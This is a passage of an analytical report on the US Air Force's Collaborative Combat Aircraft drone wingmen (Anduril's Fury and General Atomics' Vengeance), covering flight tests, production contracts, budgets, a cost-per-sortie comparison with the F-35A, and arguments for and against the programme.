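A Fury also flew in formation with an F-35A in July, although Anduril did not release images until September. The YFQ-42A flew alongside crewed fighters that summer too. The fighter pilots did not control the drones in any of these flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, therefore described Anduril as still working towards a "true" teaming demonstration. Formation flight is a necessary step, because a wingman must be able to hold its position safely near a fighter, but photos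 of it can easily give the impression that one aircraft is commanding the other.

Anduril said it had already tested controlling the drone from a fighter in simulations, first with the software alone and then with real aircraft hardware connected to a simulator. In the flight test in early October, an F-22 pilot acted as what the Air Force called an airborne "quarterback" and gave "high-level tactical directives" to one Fury. The drone's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

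Another F-22 pilot had already used a tablet to command a drone in flight on 21 October 2025, as Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reported. That drone was an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics aircraft, and the flight took place over a Nevada test range. The 2026 test was new because it used one of the aircraft that the Air Force is buying. It also involved many of the people who would have to make the combination work in service. The Taiwanese news report *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* (曾, 2026) lists the test wing at Edwards, a test squadron at Nellis, an Air Force software group, the F-22 program office and the Experimental Operations Unit.

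The Air Force plans to pair CCA with the F-22 first, and is still considering the F-35A, the F-16 and two versions of the F-15. The October result therefore applies to the combination that should enter service first. It doesn't show that an F-35 pilot could do the same, since each type of fighter needs its own displays and data links.

In between, the Air Force planned to send its drones to Emerald Flag, which would be their first large-scale exercise. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described it in mid-September as a new opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. The article came out before the exercise, so it doesn't report how well they performed.

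### Two Furies together

The first formation flight by multiple CCA under Hivemind took place on 26 October at the Nevada Test and Training Range and was reported on 9 November. The formation consisted of two Furies, according to *FQ-44A Fury*, an article in the Greek magazine Ptisi (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes it as "multi-ship", which could suggest a large group or a mixture of the two types. The flight did not test whether a Fury and a Vengeance can work together, which the Air Force will need if it operates a mixed fleet.

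The two Furies practised tactics against enemy aircraft beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see and positioning matters more than the tight turns of a dogfight. One aircraft might approach from the side while the other attacks from the front, and each has to adjust when the other moves. This was considerable progress from eight months earlier, when tests were showing that Hivemind could run on a single Fury.

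It is less clear who was directing the pair. According to an AI-generated summary attached to the Greek article, an operator on the ground gave general instructions and did not have to guide the aircraft continuously. This fits the Air Force's description of mission autonomy, but the magazine warns that its AI summaries may contain errors.

### Harder tests

In combat, a Fury would have to do several of these things at once while an enemy turned away from the missile, released decoys and tried to jam its radar. Engineers can program a digital target to turn, but testing every step from detection to hit requires a physical one. A target drone would be the natural next step for the Fury, as it was for the Ghost Bat, though it would still be easier to hit than a fighter with a pilot fighting back.

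Heavy jamming would test the link between the pilot and the drone, on which the Air Force's promise of human control depends. None of the announcements above describes an attempt to cut that link during a flight. The Greek article's AI summary lists limited communications and electronic warfare among the subjects for future tests. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such test has taken place, because the Air Force would have good reason to keep secret how much jamming its drones can withstand.

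The October flights also tested two parts of the wingman idea separately. In one, a fighter pilot directed a single drone. In the other, two drones coordinated with each other, apparently under the direction of someone on the ground who wasn't also flying a fighter. Neither flight showed that one pilot can direct several drones in combat, which is how the drones are supposed to give the Air Force greater numbers.

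The Air Force wants to field Increment 1 before the end of the decade, so it has perhaps three years for such tests, but it has already ordered the aircraft. If the tests reveal a software fault like the one that caused the April crash, engineers can correct it across the fleet fairly cheaply. Insufficient range, or an airframe that is too easy to see on radar, would be much harder to fix.

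## Are drone wingmen worth the money?

The Air Force says a Fury or a Vengeance costs less than $30 million, roughly a third of the price of an F-35A. Whether that is good value depends mainly on how often an enemy would shoot the drones down, how well they protect crewed fighters, and how much they cost to maintain. There is little public evidence on any of these, but the Air Force has already decided to buy at least 150 drones.

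### The June 2026 order

On 17 June 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force gave Anduril and General Atomics contracts to finish developing their aircraft and build the first three production batches. It did not disclose the value of the contracts, the size of each batch or how it will divide the aircraft between the companies. Col. Timothy Helfrich said only that the goal of 150 "does kind of set a lower limit", according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026).

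Helfrich said the Air Force judged the bidders on schedule, cost and performance. Keeping two companies protects the Air Force if one design runs into trouble, and lets it order more from whichever company delivers faster. The Air Force also expects continued competition to push prices down. It does not intend to let the three losing companies back into Increment 1, so only two companies are now competing.

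Two fleets also need two sets of spare parts, two maintenance courses and two rounds of weapons testing. If the companies split 150 aircraft evenly, each would build 75 and lose some of the savings of a long production run. The duplication would cause the most trouble at a remote island airfield, where every spare part has to arrive by ship or transport plane. A-GRA, the shared software standard, does not reduce the mechanical duplication. The Air Force has not published an estimate of these extra costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether competition will save more than duplication costs.

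### Targets, budgets and the factory

The Air Force wants more than 150 CCA by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September, Secretary Troy Meink added a goal of at least 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Vengeance and Fury*). This was an increase over the service's recent plans (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

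For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Air Force requested $996.5 million to buy CCA and roughly $1.4 billion to develop them. At $30 million each, the $996.5 million would buy at most 33 aircraft, and fewer after spares and ground equipment. The Air Force would then have to buy almost 60 aircraft in each of the next two lots to reach 150. Another 350 aircraft, to reach 500, could cost a further $10.5 billion.

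The schedule is also tight. Fighters generally enter service two or three years after the military buys them, according to the Congressional Budget Office's July 2026 study, *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040*. At that pace, if the three lots come a year apart, the last would arrive around 2031. To meet its first target, the Air Force needs the companies to build drones faster than the industry builds fighters.

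Congress has been supportive so far. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $977 million for buying CCA, about 2% less than the request. According to Air Force Times' *House committee advances spending bill with cuts to Air Force flying hours* (2026), the committee sent the bill to the full House in June, when the Senate Appropriations Committee had not yet released its version.

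Helfrich said he would order the first lot as soon as Congress approved the 2027 money, but Congress usually approves budgets late. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Defense Budget* (2026) that the Pentagon had relied on stopgap funding in all but four of the last 49 fiscal years. Stopgap laws normally prevent the military from starting new production, so they could delay the drones even if most lawmakers want them.

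Without waiting for that money, Anduril has spent nearly $1 billion on Arsenal-1, a factory in Ohio that will also make missiles and smaller drones, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A Fury CCA is Now in Production* (2026). The company announced the start of Fury production there on 24 March and rolled out the first Ohio-built aircraft in late July. General Atomics said that month that full-scale manufacturing of its own drone was under way, though The Aviationist (2026) could not tell whether one had left the production line.

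One aircraft in four months is a poor guide to the factory's eventual speed, because the first on a new line is usually slow to build. If Anduril builds half of the 150 aircraft over three years, it must finish one about every two weeks. If it keeps that share as the total grows from 150 in 2030 to 500 in 2032, it must finish one about every four days, unless newer designs make up part of the total. Anduril chose a simple design, common parts and ordinary machine tools to make such rates possible, but it has not yet demonstrated them.

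### What one aircraft costs

The exact price is classified. Helfrich told reporters that the Air Force was meeting or beating its target of a third of an F-35's price. Air & Space Forces Magazine put that target at "roughly less than $30 million" per aircraft. An F-35A from a recent production lot cost about $82.5 million, a third of which is $27.5 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (2026). Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) gives an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 drones, but that figure is based on the Air Force's original price target, so it does not independently confirm the price.

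The purchase price also leaves out most of what the fleet will cost. *Ready Player None* (Sharp, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, estimated that developing, buying and operating 1,000 CCA for ten years each would cost $35 billion to $55 billion, even at $9 million per aircraft. Applying the method implied by those figures to a $30 million aircraft gives a total of roughly $70 billion to $105 billion.

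The range is wide because the Air Force had not published its expected upkeep costs. Sharp surveyed 38 experts from the Pentagon, industry and think tanks, who disagreed about those costs. He then assumed that upkeep would make up 40% or 60% of the total. The Congressional Research Service reports that Air Force officials expect upkeep to cost less than that, because crews could train in simulators while the aircraft stay on the ground. This is plausible, since pilots of crewed fighters have to fly regularly to keep up their skills. But mechanics and the people who load missiles still need practice on real aircraft, and a drone in storage still needs inspections.

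F-35s are also expensive to keep. GAO cites an estimate of $1.6 trillion to operate and maintain the US fleet over its lifetime. Sharp's most expensive CCA fleet would cost only 9% as much as the F-35 program, although the military plans to have about 2,500 F-35s and fly them for much longer.

### A worked example

A simple way to compare the two aircraft in combat is to add the expected loss of the aircraft to the cost of the missiles it fires:

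*cost per sortie = (aircraft price × chance of loss) + (missiles fired × missile price)*

The example below uses the Air Force's upper price for a CCA and the F-35A price above. The other inputs are assumptions: a missile costs $1 million, a CCA fires two and an F-35A fires four. The chances of loss are illustrative, because no public data exist for either aircraft in a war with China.

| | CCA, same risk | F-35A | CCA, higher risk |
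|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft price | $30 million | $82.5 million | $30 million |
| Chance of loss per sortie | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Expected aircraft loss | $0.6 million | $1.65 million | $1.5 million |
| Missiles fired | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Total cost per sortie | $2.6 million | $5.65 million | $3.5 million |
| Cost per missile fired | $1.30 million | $1.41 million | $1.75 million |

If the CCA and the F-35A are equally likely to be lost, the CCA is slightly cheaper per missile fired. That advantage disappears once the CCA's chance of loss is about 1.4 times the F-35A's, and a drone that flies ahead of the fighters will probably face more danger than they do. The price of the missile does not affect the 1.4 threshold because it is the same for both aircraft.

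The Air Force wants the CCA to accompany a fighter, whereas this comparison treats it as a replacement. Suppose an F-35A has a 5% chance of being lost on a sortie when it flies alone and a 2% chance with two drones in front. The drones would reduce expected fighter losses by $2.5 million per sortie. If each drone had a 4% chance of being lost, expected drone losses would be $2.4 million, so the drones would just about pay for themselves before counting their missiles and upkeep. They would also lower the pilot's risk of death. If they reduced the fighter's risk by only one percentage point, they would be worth the money only if the targets they hit or the pilots they saved made up the difference.

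### The case for buying them

CBO projects that the US military's crewed fighter fleet will shrink from 3,300 in 2025 to about 3,000 in 2029 before growing again. The projection does not count CCA, but the first 150 should arrive when the Air Force's own fighter fleet is near its smallest. Many existing fighters also can't perform every mission. Only 25% of F-35s were fully mission capable in fiscal 2025 (Scanlon, 2026, *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*).

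Replacing crewed fighters during a war would take too long. CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* warns that, after heavy losses in a war with China, the Air Force could wait far longer than two or three years for new ones. A drone needs no ejection seat, cockpit displays or life support, so it should be easier to build. But manufacturers would still have to build drones quickly. If 150 drones each flew once a day with a 5% chance of being lost on each flight, about half would be gone in two weeks.

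War games support the argument for more aircraft but raise doubts about where to base them. The think tank CSIS simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). The defenders usually stopped the invasion but lost hundreds of aircraft, most of them on the ground. Sharp quotes the report's finding that attacks on airbases left the US and Japan with "insufficient aircraft to conduct both air superiority operations and strikes simultaneously". More aircraft would help with that shortage, but drones parked at those bases would be exposed to the same missiles, and the game is not evidence that CCA would change the outcome.

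Sharp also modelled how many CCA could be in the air during a war over Taiwan and which bases could support them. He compared drones that patrol near the island with drones that make hit-and-run attacks from farther away. The two approaches required different aircraft designs, support systems and numbers of spare aircraft, and neither was best in every respect. In 2025 he criticised the Air Force for promoting CCA for many missions without choosing among them. Helfrich has since confirmed that Increment 1 is for air superiority, which partly answers that criticism, but he has not publicly chosen between patrols and hit-and-run attacks.

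The benefit of losing a drone instead of a pilot is easier to see. Of the 42 US aircraft on a congressional list of losses and damage from this year's US operation against Iran, 25 were drones, with nobody on board (Scanlon, 2026, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged*). The operation was called Epic Fury but had no connection to Anduril's aircraft. The count alone does not establish whether the drones were easier to hit or commanders sent them into greater danger.

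### The case against

Distance is a serious problem in the Pacific. The Air Force puts CCA's combat radius, the distance an aircraft can fly to a fight and still return, at 700 nautical miles. Anduril says that the Fury's radius "significantly exceeds" that of current crewed fighters. But Guam is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, so a CCA based on Guam would need refuelling in the air or another airfield on the way. Okinawa is close enough, but it is within range of far more Chinese missiles.

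The Air Force's answer is to spread aircraft across many small airfields, so that China has to find and attack them all. It practised this with both types of CCA in Nevada in July. But every extra airfield needs fuel, missiles, mechanics and protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers ask for the Air Force's plans to store, transport and maintain hundreds of large drones. Sharp adds that China could pressure US allies to refuse access to their airfields, a problem that improving the aircraft would not solve.

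China could also try to make the drones less useful in the air. If its forces learned to tell CCA from crewed fighters at long range, they could save their best missiles for the fighters. The drones would still be dangerous if they carried missiles, but they would make poorer decoys. China might also build more cheap drones, and it has more experience than the US at mass-producing inexpensive weapons.

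Costs may rise for reasons that have little to do with the airframe. Sharp points to the Lightning Bug, a US reconnaissance drone from the Vietnam War, which needed crewed escorts and an expensive system for catching it in mid-air. For CCA, he expects the hidden costs to be in software and logistics. The price of under $30 million may not include mission autonomy, which the Air Force buys separately.

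Sharp found that even at the target price, the Air Force's planned aircraft purchases would probably exceed its budget from 2028. He thought the service might then cut CCA to protect its crewed fighters. Buying fewer drones each year would also make each one more expensive. Still, he praised the program's rapid progress and concluded that it could succeed if the Air Force paid as much attention to bases, maintenance and organisation as to technology.

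The last objection is that the Air Force ordered production too early. Neither aircraft had fired a missile at the time, and Trevithick described the program as still deep in development. The Air Force has taken a similar risk with its new T-7 training jet. It approved production in April, but most developmental testing will not finish until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

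GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the Pentagon's fast-track process between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which often delayed a usable weapon. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately. The findings are a reason for caution about fast-track programs in general, but the report does not assess CCA individually, so it does not show whether the Fury has the same problem.

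The Air Force replies that the early contracts reflect how mature the aircraft are, and that both are "ready for full-scale manufacturing". The flight tests support this more for basic flying than for combat. Buying in lots limits the risk, because if the first lot is about 30 aircraft and testing uncovers a fault, the Air Force can correct the design before it buys the rest. Anduril's first production aircraft will also go to testing before they enter service. That protection would weaken if the Air Force sharply increased its orders to reach 500 before finishing the hardest tests.

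### Increment 2

The Air Force is running Increment 2 as a separate competition and has given early development contracts to nine companies. Up to six designs could move ahead, and the current phase of refining concepts could end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead*). The Air Force has not decided what these aircraft must do. The Aviationist expects two likely competitors, Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue and Lockheed Martin's Vectis, to carry their weapons internally, which would make them harder to detect than an armed Fury.

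Better stealth would probably raise the price. In the worked example, a $45 million drone would have to be a third less likely to be lost than a $30 million one to have the same expected loss per sortie. It might achieve that, but the Air Force would get fewer aircraft for the same money, and the original reason for buying CCA was to have more aircraft.

The 2032 target makes the choice more urgent. At the usual pace of fighter production, the Air Force would have to order most of the 500 aircraft by about 2030. Increment 2 may not be ready for large orders by then, so the service could buy many more Furies and Vengeances before it knows whether a stealthier drone would be worth the extra cost.
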